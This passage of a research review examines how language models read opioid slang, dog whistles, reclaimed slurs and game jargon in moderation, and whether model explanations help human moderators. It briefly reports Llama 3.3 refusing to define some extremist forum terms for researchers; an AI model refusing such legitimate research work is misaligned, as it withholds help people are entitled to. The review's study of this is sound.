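Models do better when they only have to decide whether a post uses a term in a particular sense. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tweets containing words such as "smack", which can mean heroin or a blow, and "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand. Only 28 of the 5,895 tweets with "smack" concerned opioids. A word list that flagged every one of the 5,895 would have an F1 score of 0.009, while the models scored between 0.540 and 0.862. In a separate set of tweets, a human annotator had judged one that mentioned "actavis" unrelated to opioids, but all four models flagged it. The researchers looked the word up, found that it was the name of a company that used to make codeine cough syrup, and decided that the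 models were probably right.

To imitate new slang, Carpenter and colleagues took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 that used the same words innocently, and replaced the slang with the names of Pokémon, the video game creatures. The models could not have learned these names as words for drugs.

| Average of the four models | Score on tweets with invented slang |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.784 |
| Precision (share of flagged tweets that concerned opioids) | 0.981 |
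| Recall (share of opioid tweets that the models flagged) | 0.587 |

The models almost never raised a false alarm, and they recognised most of the 80 opioid tweets from context alone, though they missed about 33. Carpenter and colleagues reasonably call this a strong result compared with word lists, which cannot recognise a term until somebody adds it. Pokémon names may be harder than real new slang, because the models already associate them with a game.

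The study scored only the labels, not the written reasoning that Carpenter and colleagues had the models produce before each answer. A model could correctly answer "yes" because a tweet described withdrawal symptoms, without knowing whether the invented word meant heroin, fentanyl or a pill. Anyone with the outputs could check how often the reasoning identified the right drug.

*From Utterances to Networks* (Wang, Underwood and Sun, 2026) tested how well language models recognize slang when given its definition. The study used glossaries that moderators had compiled for Reddit communities, and human annotators marked which glossary terms appeared in their slang sense in 1,333 comments. The researchers tested only small open models because they needed to label roughly 100 million comments at low cost. Given a comment, one term and its definition, Google's Gemma-4-E4B detected whether the comment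 used the term in that sense with an F1 score of 93.4 out of 100. The score fell to 84.0 when the model received the community's whole glossary and had to identify the relevant terms itself. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the longer prompt, which often led the models to add commentary instead of following the output format.

A small model can therefore apply a definition well if it receives the right one, but a glossary can't help with a term that the moderators haven't added yet.

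### What newer models and retrieval have fixed

Newer models know many more words than older ones. In KoAGE, GPT-4o correctly defined 22.1% of the words from before its cutoff, GPT-5 51.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.5%. Newer models are also much better at detecting toxic neologisms. Gemini scored 36 points higher than GPT-4o in the SeTox test, though part of that lead may be due to timing, because the words in a fixed test gradually enter training data. Switching to a newer model helps less with the most recent slang. Gemini 3 Flash defined 64.9% of the Korean words from before its January 2025 cutoff but only 25.8% of those from after it.

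Web search helps most with words that are too recent for the model to know. Kim and colleagues tested this on three models, using 46 to 55 words per model that appeared after that model's cutoff.

| Model | Correct definitions from the word alone | With one example sentence | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15% | 17% | 52% |

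GPT-5.6 Sol gave partly correct definitions for another 23% of the words, so with search it was completely wrong on only about 7%. Like SeTox's figures, these may be optimistic because the test favours words that are documented on the web. Kim and colleagues found many of their newest words through web searches. Even so, 46 words were too new for all three models, and for nine of these, no model found an exact definition with search. For two of the nine, an example sentence was enough for at least one model, so it makes sense to give a model both the post and the search results, as SeTox does.

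Better definitions may do little for overall accuracy. In *GMP*, a benchmark of moderation under changing rules, web search gave the Chinese model Kimi K2 a small but consistent improvement, but also raised costs and lengthened delays. *GMP* (2026) concludes that the main difficulties are reasoning and following the policy, and recommends leaving search off in large real-time systems. These findings are compatible with the SeTox results because every sentence in Cui and colleagues' main test contains a neologism, while only some posts in ordinary moderation do. An average over all posts can also hide a large improvement in the explanations for posts that contain neologisms.

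A platform could save money by searching only when a post contains an unfamiliar term. That should work for new words, but it is harder with "Android", because the model has already learned another meaning for the word and may not trigger a search.

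## Coded terms and jargon with a second meaning for insiders

A model can also misinterpret a familiar word that has a second meaning within a group. A writer may use the group's meaning to hide hostility, to speak to fellow members, or to talk about a job or a game.

People often call a coded hostile term a dog whistle, because only the intended audience hears the message. A model that doesn't know the code is likely to miss the hostility and explain the post as harmless. Reclaimed words, insults that their targets now use for themselves, tend to cause false alarms instead. Jargon can cause either mistake, since a model may take "kill" in a game chat for a threat or miss an insult that only players understand.

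| Post | Poor explanation | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "No more expensive than teachers and Swedes" | Not toxic. The writer is comparing prices, perhaps with a service in Sweden. | Possibly toxic. On some French forums, "Swedes" is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. If the writer means them, this is probably a complaint about what they cost the public. |
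| "We fought hard for queer rights." | Toxic. The post contains a slur for LGBTQ+ people. | Not toxic. "Queer" can be an insult, but many LGBTQ+ people use it for themselves, and the writer is supporting their rights. |
| "I'll kill their mid again when he respawns." | Toxic. The writer threatens to kill someone. | Not toxic. In games such as Dota 2, "mid" is the player in the middle lane, and characters return after they die. |
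| "Our mid is feeding again, just uninstall." | Not toxic. The writer is discussing food and software. | Toxic. "Feeding" means dying so often that the other team gets stronger, and the writer tells a teammate to quit the game. |

The French post is a translation of a real comment in ToxiFrench. The sentence about queer rights comes from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers. The game messages are invented.

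### Hostility that a model explains away

The poor explanation of the French post is close to what GPT-4o-mini wrote when Delaval and colleagues used it to produce training material for ToxiFrench. GPT-4o-mini summarised the post as a price comparison and suggested that "Swedes" might refer to the cost of living or a service in Sweden. Delaval and colleagues don't give the post's label, so it is unclear whether the misreading affected the label.

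They point out that a human annotator who didn't know the code would probably make the same mistake. That is a fair defence of the model, but the annotator might notice that it is odd to list Swedes beside teachers. GPT-4o-mini expressed some doubt, but only about which literal meaning was right.

The same model correctly explained "Aldophite Laire" as a play on "Adolf Hitler". A model can decode that name from its sound without having seen it before, but neither the spelling nor the sound of "Swedes" suggests a link to North Africa.

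A model can also explain a term wrongly and still give the sentence a high toxicity score. Delaval and colleagues tested their finished model on an Italian sentence that called for killing "sodomites", a hostile word for gay men. The model defined the word as people who have sex with minors and summarised the sentence as a call for violence against paedophiles. It gave the sentence 9 out of 10 for toxicity. Delaval and colleagues present this output as evidence that the model's reasoning transfers to other languages, and they don't mention the misreading. A moderator who relied on the explanation would record the wrong target and, under a policy that protects people because of their sexual orientation, could classify a clear case of hate speech as some other kind of violation.

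### Defining extremist vocabulary

Researchers can test a model's knowledge of coded terms by asking it to define them. Mendelsohn and colleagues did this in 2023 with a glossary of dog whistles, according to *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025). The model gave the hidden meanings more accurately when the prompt explained what a dog whistle was. Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested whether it could spot dog whistles in real posts, but on only five examples.

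De Kock and colleagues ran a larger test on the vocabularies of Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist forum whose name is short for "involuntary celibates". They had Llama 3.3 define 300 terms from each forum, using four different prompts per term. Experts then graded the 2,400 definitions as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

Llama correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms when the prompt contained only the term and an explanation of in-group language. This rose to 90.3% when the prompt also described the forum and its ideology and included ten posts using the term. Including only one post had helped a little. For Stormfront, the score with ten posts was 73.5%, not much better than with one. De Kock and colleagues suggest that this is because Stormfront uses more acronyms and symbols, which context does little to explain. For example, one post ended with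 "KLASP", which stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Llama expanded it to "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount", which matches the initials but loses the reference to the Klan.

Some mistakes hid references to violence. A post on Incels described a film about "normies roping and mentalcels going ER". On that forum, "roping" means suicide, and "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. Llama's version described average people forming romantic relationships and isolated intellectuals experiencing extreme distress or rage. A moderator who saw only this version would have no reason to check the original post.

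Recognising that a word belongs to a group's vocabulary is easier than defining it. Many Incels terms contain recurring parts such as "-cel" and "-maxx". In a separate test of whether models could identify in-group language, the best model had an F1 score of 80.0 out of 100, which fell to 71.0 when terms with common parts were removed. Yet these parts made little difference to the definitions from Llama, which sometimes took "-cel" to refer to excelling.

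Developers often remove toxic text from training data so that models don't imitate it. De Kock and colleagues suggest this may also leave models with less knowledge of toxic vocabulary, which could partly explain these gaps. Llama also refused to define a few terms on the grounds that they were hate speech, mostly when the prompt did not mention research. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so newer models may know more of these terms.

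### Words that are only partly disguised

GPT-4 did better on anti-Muslim slurs in *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* by Ul Mustafa, Dupart and colleagues (2025). They collected posts from sites such as 4chan and Gab. Many of the posts used distorted forms of "Muslim" or "Islam" that included a word for dirt or vermin. GPT-4 scored each post from 0 to 1 for hate towards Muslims and briefly explained the score. The average score was 0.88, and Ul Mustafa and colleagues conclude that advanced LLMs understand these terms.

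The scores are weak evidence of understanding. Ul Mustafa and colleagues compare the average with a neutral value of 0.5 but not with scores for harmless posts, so a model that gave every post 0.88 would have passed. The prompt also revealed the target by asking about hate towards Muslims. In several explanations, GPT-4 did little more than call a term derogatory towards Muslims, which someone who had never seen the word could have guessed from the prompt and the tone of the post.

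GPT-4 had more trouble with words that also have ordinary uses. "Mohammedan" is an old-fashioned word for a Muslim that people on these sites use as an insult. GPT-4 gave a score of 0.9 to a post predicting that France would fall to "the mohammedan wretches", and in its explanation it identified "wretches" as the derogatory word. It gave 0.1 to "Their Mohammedan friends will give them a quick boost at the start", explaining that the term was outdated but did not seem hostile here. The sentence alone isn't enough to tell whether GPT-4 missed an insult or interpreted the word reasonably. In another post, the writer used "abdul" as a mocking name for a Muslim. GPT-4 gave the post the maximum score because of a different slur and did not mention "abdul" in its explanation, so it might have missed the insult without that slur.

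Recognizing that a word is hostile also isn't enough to explain a post. When GPT-4 sorted posts by theme, its F1 score was 0.88 for attacks on the Prophet Muhammad, which often repeated the same few accusations, but only 0.53 for attacks on Muslim immigrants.

### Telling a model what kinds of code exist

Writers can hide a meaning in several ways, and each requires different knowledge to decode. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes six: irony, metaphor, puns, abbreviations, idioms and argot, which is the private language of a group. For example, a model needs to know how the characters sound to understand a Chinese pun, and what the letters stand for to understand "txl", an abbreviation of *tóng xìng liàn* ("homosexual"). Even people found the types hard to tell apart. When three annotators sorted 200 posts into these and a few rarer types, their agreement was 0.43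 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Wei and colleagues then added the names of the six types, explanations of them, examples, or some combination of these to the prompts for three models from 2023. They tried seven versions with each model and compared each version with the plain prompt, making 21 comparisons per dataset. The extra information raised the F1 score in only two of the 21 comparisons on Chinese posts, but in 17 on the English Implicit Hate Corpus.

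One reason for the mixed results may be that a general description of abbreviations doesn't explain what a particular abbreviation means. It may only make the model more likely to label a comment as hateful. In one mistake that Wei and colleagues attribute to the added information, a model labeled a harmless comment as implicit hate because it contained "xswl", the Chinese equivalent of "LOL". The six types produced more consistent gains when Wei and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the models' internal numbers, but that classifier writes no explanation. In all of these tests, Wei and colleagues scored only the labels.

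### Dialect and reclaimed words

A system that has learned to associate certain words with hostility will also flag people who use them without it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence. Sap and others (2019) found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The human labels were part of the problem, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its probable dialect. A 2021 study found that a toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The service scored teasing between friends as hostile.

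HateCheck includes pairs of sentences that use the same word in different ways, such as "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you". In 2021, HateCheck tested four classifiers. They correctly labelled as harmless only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but nearly all those with harmless swearing. They had evidently learned to recognize swearing used for emphasis, but not slurs used in solidarity.

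Sabadin and colleagues ran newer systems on HateCheck and its versions in other languages. They compared harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, including reclaimed slurs and replies that quote hate in order to oppose it, with hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swearing. These are the results for English:

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 52.7% | 60.7% |
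| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% |

PolyGuard caught almost all the implicit hate, but largely by flagging everything that looked similar. The larger Qwen3Guard missed less hate and wrongly flagged less harmless text than the smaller one, so more capable models can reduce both errors. The improvement did not extend to Hindi written in Latin letters, where the larger model missed 77.1% of the implicit hate. The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are guardrail models, so moderating hate speech is outside their intended use. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems.

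Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems both raise false alarms and miss hate because they judge a message by its wording instead of by what the writer is doing with it. This fits reclaimed words well, since a writer can use "queer" to support or to attack. It helps less with coded terms, because nobody can tell what the writer of the French post is doing without knowing who the "Swedes" are. Sabadin and colleagues accept that recognising behaviour still requires understanding the language.

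Their results concern labels, so they don't show whether a model that flagged a reclaimed word knew its friendly use.

### Definitions of queer slang

In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) tested the first possibility by asking models to define terms. Their dataset, Slang-Q, has 1,024 English sentences from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. The sentences contain 77 terms from queer communities, including identity labels, reclaimed words and expressions such as "tea", which can mean gossip.

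They gave the model either the term alone or the term with its sentence, and the prompt described the model as either a language expert or an expert on queer internet slang. They then graded 200 definitions by hand, 50 for each row of this table.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Term alone, language expert | 70% | 4% | 26% |
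| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Term with sentence, slang expert | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Term alone, language expert | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Term with sentence, slang expert | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Without help, the models often gave a word's everyday meaning, such as the animal for "bear", which can also mean a type of gay man. Both models could define "lesbotorium" only when they were given the sentence it appeared in.

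Denitto and Savoldi changed both parts of the prompt at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. They also scored all four combinations automatically with BERTScore, which rose only from 0.85 to 0.86 for both models, while the share of correct definitions in the hand-graded sample rose by 26 to 30 percentage points. An automatic score can therefore fail to distinguish a definition of the animal from a definition of the slang.

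The best results would also be harder to achieve in moderation, because the slang-expert prompt told the model that the term was queer slang, which a moderation system usually has to work out. Claude may also have seen many of the sentences in training, since it could often pick out the original from slightly altered versions. Denitto and Savoldi removed ambiguous sentences and those with harmful or vulgar content, so Slang-Q tests whether a model can define a friendly use but not whether it can distinguish one from an attack.

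Even definitions that captured the main meaning sometimes left out facts a moderator would need. Some did not mention that a term came from African American or Latinx queer communities, that people had reclaimed it, or that it could still hurt when outsiders used it. Defining "queer" as "a word for LGBTQ+ people" is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone decide between the two HateCheck sentences.

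### Game chat

Players of competitive games routinely talk about killing each other, and they also have their own insults. In *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 messages, 32 of them toxic, from Dota 2, a game in which two teams fight to destroy each other's base. The counts in this table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

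| Model | Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Toxic messages caught (of 32) | Harmless messages flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 79% | 27 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | Five fixed examples | 67% | 30 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 | Five similar messages | 67% | 31 | 32 |
| GPT-4 | None | 91% | 29 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | Five fixed examples | 83% | 25 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | Five similar messages | 88% | 30 | 10 |

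GPT-3.5's false alarms included ordinary game terms, nicknames and criticism of how someone had played. GPT-4 handled the game terms better. With only 100 messages, small differences may be due to chance, but the examples clearly made GPT-3.5 flag far too many harmless messages. The examples showed how other messages had been labelled but didn't explain what the players' words meant. A short glossary of the game's terms might work better, but Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen didn't test one.

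A simpler classifier trained only on Wikipedia comments was also tested on a larger set of Dota 2 messages. About 94% of the messages it flagged were toxic, but it missed 39% of the toxic ones. Some of the abuse in the game evidently differs from abuse on Wikipedia, though the figures don't show how much of the difference is due to jargon.

*Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues, 2026) used Microsoft's Phi-4 to label about 20 million chat messages from Twitch, a site where people watch others play video games. The model received each message with the previous ten seconds of chat, and it labelled 2.4% of messages toxic. To check the labels, three game researchers independently judged 100 messages. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the model's average agreement with the researchers was 0.53, and their agreement with one another was 0.55.

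The model therefore agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was only moderate. Its F1 score of 94.5 out of 100 comes from a separate dataset of general language, so it is weak evidence of how well the model understands gaming slang. Fuchs and colleagues also compared the categories assigned to toxic messages, and in 30.6% of the disagreements, the model chose "bullying" where a person chose "profanity". This difference would matter in an explanation, because a viewer who swears at a bad move has not necessarily attacked anyone.

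Neither gaming study evaluated explanations. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen asked for a one-word label and capped the output at 16 tokens, which leaves little room for a reason. Most research on insider language also scores only labels. De Kock et al. and Denitto and Savoldi had people grade definitions of single terms, but not reasons for calling a post toxic. To test explanations of jargon, researchers could ask experienced players to judge the model's definition of a term separately from its toxicity label, especially in messages where a word such as "feeding" or "kill" could have either its ordinary or its gaming meaning.

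### Meaning, community and uncertainty

A correct explanation of insider language should define the term, name the community that uses it with that meaning, and indicate how likely it is that the writer meant it that way.

The community matters because the same sentence can have different probable meanings in different places. By Bayes' rule,

odds of the insider meaning = odds for this word in this community × P(sentence | insider meaning) / P(sentence | ordinary meaning)

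Suppose half the uses of "Swedes" on one French forum are coded references to people of North African or Middle Eastern descent, compared with one in 100 on a general news site. If the rest of a sentence is five times as likely when the word is coded, the probability that the writer means the coded sense is 83% on the forum but only 5% on the news site. The explanation "'Swedes' is a slur" would therefore usually be wrong about a post on the news site.

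When de Kock and colleagues added example posts to the prompt and named the forum they came from, most models recognised more of the in-group terms but also mistook more ordinary words for them. The explanation should also avoid guessing who the writer is. It can say that many LGBTQ+ people use a word for themselves, which a reader can check, but it should not say that the word is harmless because the writer is gay. If the model changes its label because of such guesses, it may treat people differently for using the same words.

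Uncertainty can concern either the meaning of a term or the writer's intention. If a model has not learned what "KLASP" stands for, its explanation should mark the term as unknown instead of inventing a motto. A model may also have learned both meanings of "Mohammedan" but be unable to determine the writer's attitude. A moderator can resolve the first kind of uncertainty by looking up the term or asking someone who knows the forum, but may need to read the rest of the conversation to resolve the second.

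Providing more examples doesn't always reveal a term's coded meaning. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts that de Kock and colleagues gave Llama for that term were about real helicopters. The literal definition fit those posts but didn't explain the coded use. A good explanation of such a post would give the literal meaning and mention the coded one only if something in the post suggested it.

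Hedging with phrases such as "may refer to" is not enough, as GPT-4o-mini's guesses about Sweden show. A developer can check whether a model's stated confidence is accurate by collecting the glosses it rates as 70% likely and asking members of the relevant community how many are right. If the share is far from 70%, moderators should not use the model's confidence to decide which glosses to check.

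## Whether explanations help moderators

An explanation could help a moderator decide faster or more accurately, notice when the classifier is wrong, or review distressing material with less strain. Researchers have to measure these outcomes separately because they can conflict. For example, a moderator who accepts every label without reading the post will be fast but will miss all of the classifier's errors.

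### Why more trust is not a benefit in itself

People who trust a classifier more will follow it more often, which helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. Suppose the classifier is right with probability c. If a moderator follows correct labels with probability f and overrides wrong ones with probability r, then:

moderator's accuracy = c × f + (1 − c) × r

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice based on more than one kind of data. The advice was correct in 75% of trials. With plain advice, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. When the researchers added explanations and separate advice for each kind of data, participants followed 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. Overall accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because participants became more willing to agree with the AI, though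 they were no better at telling good advice from bad. At the same rates of following and overriding, the richer advice would have lowered their accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time.

A classifier with high average accuracy could still be wrong about most posts that contain new slang. Moderators are also likely to depend on explanations most for these posts.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect for answers written by LLMs. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They also made participants more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Ratings of usefulness or trust, like those in the survey of AI researchers, can't reveal this problem because they record opinions rather than decisions.

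### Tagged words and professional moderators

Most studies of moderation use crowd workers, but *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) studied 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator decided whether 2,400 English posts from a research dataset broke the platform's policy. They judged 800 with no explanation, 800 with a generic explanation and 800 with a structured one.

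The generic explanation was the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke. The rule for the post "immigrants are parasites" might be one against dehumanising people by comparing them to insects. The structured explanation marked words in the post and tagged their roles. It would tag "immigrants" as both the target and a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

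Calabrese and colleagues estimated the effect on speed with an equation of this form:

time = b₀ + b₁ × explanation + b₂ × length of post + adjustment for the moderator

Here "explanation" is 1 if the moderator saw one and 0 otherwise, so b₁ is the number of seconds an explanation adds. For structured explanations, b₁ was −1.34 seconds. Moderators spent 18.14 seconds on an average post, so structured explanations cut the time by 7.4%, or about 18 minutes over 800 posts. For generic explanations, b₁ was 0.02 seconds, effectively zero.

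With structured explanations, nine moderators became significantly faster, three became slower, and 13 did not change speed. All three who slowed down had used the structured explanations first, while they were still getting used to the posts.

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 73% to 92% across moderators when they saw only the post. Accuracy is a rough measure here because it was judged against the dataset annotators' labels, and a professional moderator who disagreed with them may have been right.

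Some explanations were deliberately wrong. In each setting, 10% of the posts were harmless but came with an explanation of why they broke the rules, and another 10% were hateful but came with the wrong reason. Only the harmless posts tested whether moderators would accept a wrong label, since the hateful ones did break the rules. Moderators' accuracy on the harmless posts did not change significantly, so there was no clear sign that the tags misled them.

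Calabrese and colleagues used human annotations because the best available model for producing such tags had an F1 score of only about 53 out of 100. The 7.4% saving therefore estimates what good tags could achieve, and a real model's tags might save less.

After the experiment, 21 of the 25 moderators preferred the structured explanations. Fifteen had used them consistently, while only two had done so with the generic ones. When asked what makes them unsure in their regular work, moderators named slang, unknown words or symbols and a lack of cultural context. Tags don't solve this because they don't explain what a word means. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free text for difficult posts. They expect this to improve accuracy but not speed, though they did not test it.

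In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) tested tags on 100 people recruited through the crowd work site Clickworker. The posts came from the Implicit Hate Corpus, and a model trained on GPT-4o's annotations produced the tags. "Group" tags marked mentions of social groups, while "intent" tags marked words that expressed a threat, an insult or another hostile purpose.

| What participants saw with the post | Accuracy | Seconds per post |
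|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 27.0 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 |
| Intent tags on random words | 66% | 38.3 |
| The classifier's confidence | 71% | 31.8 |

The random tags slowed people down even more than the intent tags but did not improve accuracy, so the gain from intent tags can't have come just from taking longer. However, a tag such as "threat" nearly gives away the answer. Five senior moderators had also curated the posts, and the study kept only those on which at least four agreed, which may have removed the most confusing cases.

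The Clickworker participants became more accurate but slower, while the Snapchat moderators became faster without becoming more accurate. Experience is a likely reason. A professional who knows the policy may only need help finding the relevant words, whereas a newcomer may learn from the tag what to look for. The two groups also saw different posts, so comparing them can't show whether experience caused the difference.

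### Free text from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Wang and colleagues tested whether GPT-3's explanations could change people's minds. They took 100 tweets from HateXplain, 25 for each possible split of three annotators' votes between "hateful" and "normal". For every tweet, they had GPT-3 generate a direct explanation and a step-by-step explanation for each label.

2,400 crowd workers rated how hateful tweets were from 1 to 5. Different workers saw a tweet with no explanation, with one argument, or with both. The table gives the average ratings.

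| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled normal | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Direct argument that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Direct argument that it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Step-by-step argument that it is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step-by-step argument that it is not hateful | 2.69 | 3.81 |

Seeing an argument for one label usually moved people's ratings towards that label, by up to half a point, though three of the eight changes were not statistically significant. When people saw arguments for both labels, average ratings stayed close to those given with no explanation.

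Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority of three raters who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who saw none. But half of the tweets had already divided HateXplain's annotators, so a new group of three would often have reached a different majority anyway. A second group without explanations would have shown how often this happens. Some of the changed majorities may also have moved towards the dataset's label. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence that the explanations influenced people.

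It is less clear that persuasive wording caused the shifts. For hateful tweets, raters gave the direct "not hateful" arguments 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness and the step-by-step ones 2.79. Yet the direct arguments lowered the hatefulness ratings by 0.39, and the step-by-step ones by only 0.15. People may have responded to the verdict at least as much as to the reasons for it. Researchers would need another group that saw only the sentence "This tweet is not hateful" to separate the two effects.

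In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) compared good free-text explanations with flawed ones. They asked 454 crowd workers to moderate ten easy posts, ten subtly toxic ones and ten harmless ones that looked toxic. For a toxic post, the explanation named the target and the implied stereotype. For a harmless post, it might point out that the writer swears without expressing prejudice. Some workers saw explanations written by the researchers, and others saw explanations written by GPT-3.5.

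The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on subtly toxic posts and 7.7 points on harmless posts that looked toxic. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by only 2.4 points on subtly toxic posts, and only 60% of its explanations for those posts were correct. When GPT-3.5 correctly explained the stereotype about transgender people in one post, the share of workers who recognised the post as toxic rose by 20.5 percentage points. When it wrongly explained another toxic post as harmless, only 39.8% of workers judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation.

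Despite this difference in quality, workers who saw either set of explanations were similarly likely to say that they had become more aware of subtle stereotypes (about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 78% for the researchers').

Both kinds of explanation raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Showing only the name of the targeted group raised it almost as much. Zhang and colleagues infer that the extra time goes into thinking rather than reading. They consider it worthwhile for difficult posts and suggest showing explanations only for those.

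Because the researchers' explanations were always correct, they also indicated the right answer. Workers who saw them were right about 80% of the time, so they did not simply copy that answer. But no group saw the correct label without a reason, so it is unclear how much the reason itself contributed.

Later work on related tasks gives mixed results. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labelled texts for subjective tasks, some with suggestions from an LLM. The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster, and moved their labels towards the LLM's. When the researchers used the assisted labels to evaluate a model, its F1 score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56. A platform that judges its classifier by how often moderators overrule it could overestimate the classifier's accuracy in the same way.

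By contrast, participants in *LLM-Mediated XAI Explanations* (2026) assessed possible misinformation faster with explanations and did not become over-reliant on them. None of these later studies repeats Wang and colleagues' experiment with a newer model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their arguments for wrong answers may be more convincing.

### Strain, and who is reading

Moderating hate speech can harm the people who do it, especially when they belong to the group under attack. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, asked 283 crowd workers to judge 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful towards Asian people, half of them wrongly. One group saw no explanation, a second saw highlights on the words LIME identified as important, and a third saw a counterfactual, an edited version of the tweet that the classifier no longer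 flagged.

The researchers wrote the counterfactuals themselves because those from an automatic tool distorted the tweets and those from ChatGPT changed too much. The results therefore apply to human-written counterfactuals, and model-written ones might do worse.

Participants rated six negative feelings, such as sadness and fear, from 1 to 5 before and after the task. The total of their ratings rose by an average of 3.42 points with no explanation and 1.70 with highlighted words. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people look at a few words without reading the whole sentence. Reading this way might spare a moderator some distress, but it is a poor way to judge a post whose hostility is only implied.

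The accuracy results are hard to use. Participants did significantly better with highlights than with counterfactuals, but the published averages are 47.6% and 46.5%, a much smaller gap than the reported effect size implies, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Both averages are also below the 50% participants would have scored by agreeing with every flag.

Among people who saw counterfactual explanations, discomfort rose by 4.11 points for Asian participants and 1.74 for the others. Asian participants also finished faster, in 257 seconds compared with 349. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a platform could therefore save money by giving such posts to the moderators they hurt most. People who saw counterfactuals afterwards agreed slightly more with negative statements about China and South Korea than people who saw no explanation. One counterfactual removed only the hashtag "#ChineseVirus"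 from an insult about Chinese people, which could suggest that the rest of the insult was acceptable.

Most of these differences only just reached statistical significance, and the study made many comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

Nobody in the study saw a written explanation, so it can't show whether such explanations increase or reduce discomfort, but it does give researchers a reason to check. When an explanation spells out what a post implies, such as "Android people are inferior", a moderator who belongs to the targeted group has to read the insult twice. *HateBuffer* (2025) instead modifies the hateful text that moderators see.

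### Hints that add something new

An explanation is of little use to a moderator who would have noticed the same thing without it. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a model to point out what an existing judgment had probably missed. They define the value of such a hint as:

value = best accuracy with the hint and the existing judgment − best accuracy with the existing judgment alone

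The test used conversations between people and a chatbot. The existing judgment was a toxicity label from one demographic group, Asian millennial women with a degree, and the correct answer was the majority vote of all annotators. With the existing label alone, the best possible accuracy was 84.7%. Adding the model's hints raised it to 87.8%, so their value was 3.1 percentage points.

In a preregistered experiment, 232 people each judged 28 conversations. They saw the existing label for every conversation. For each set of seven, they also received one of three kinds of hint or none.

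| Additional hint | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0% to 53.9% |
| A bare "toxic" or "not toxic" label from an AI model | 48.2% | 43.8% to 52.3% |
| Patterns found by a method that ignores the existing label | 48.0% | 44.0% to 51.9% |
| Short explained signals from the trained model | 60.9% | 56.7% to 65.1% |

An explained signal named a pattern, such as "promotes violence" or "offers safe alternative", quoted a short excerpt and added one sentence of explanation. The bare label did not help, although it came from a model that was in theory at least as informative. The studies by Wang and Zhang lacked this comparison. It suggests that people needed a reason before they would make good use of the model's information, but it doesn't show whether the pattern's name, the excerpt or the sentence made the difference.

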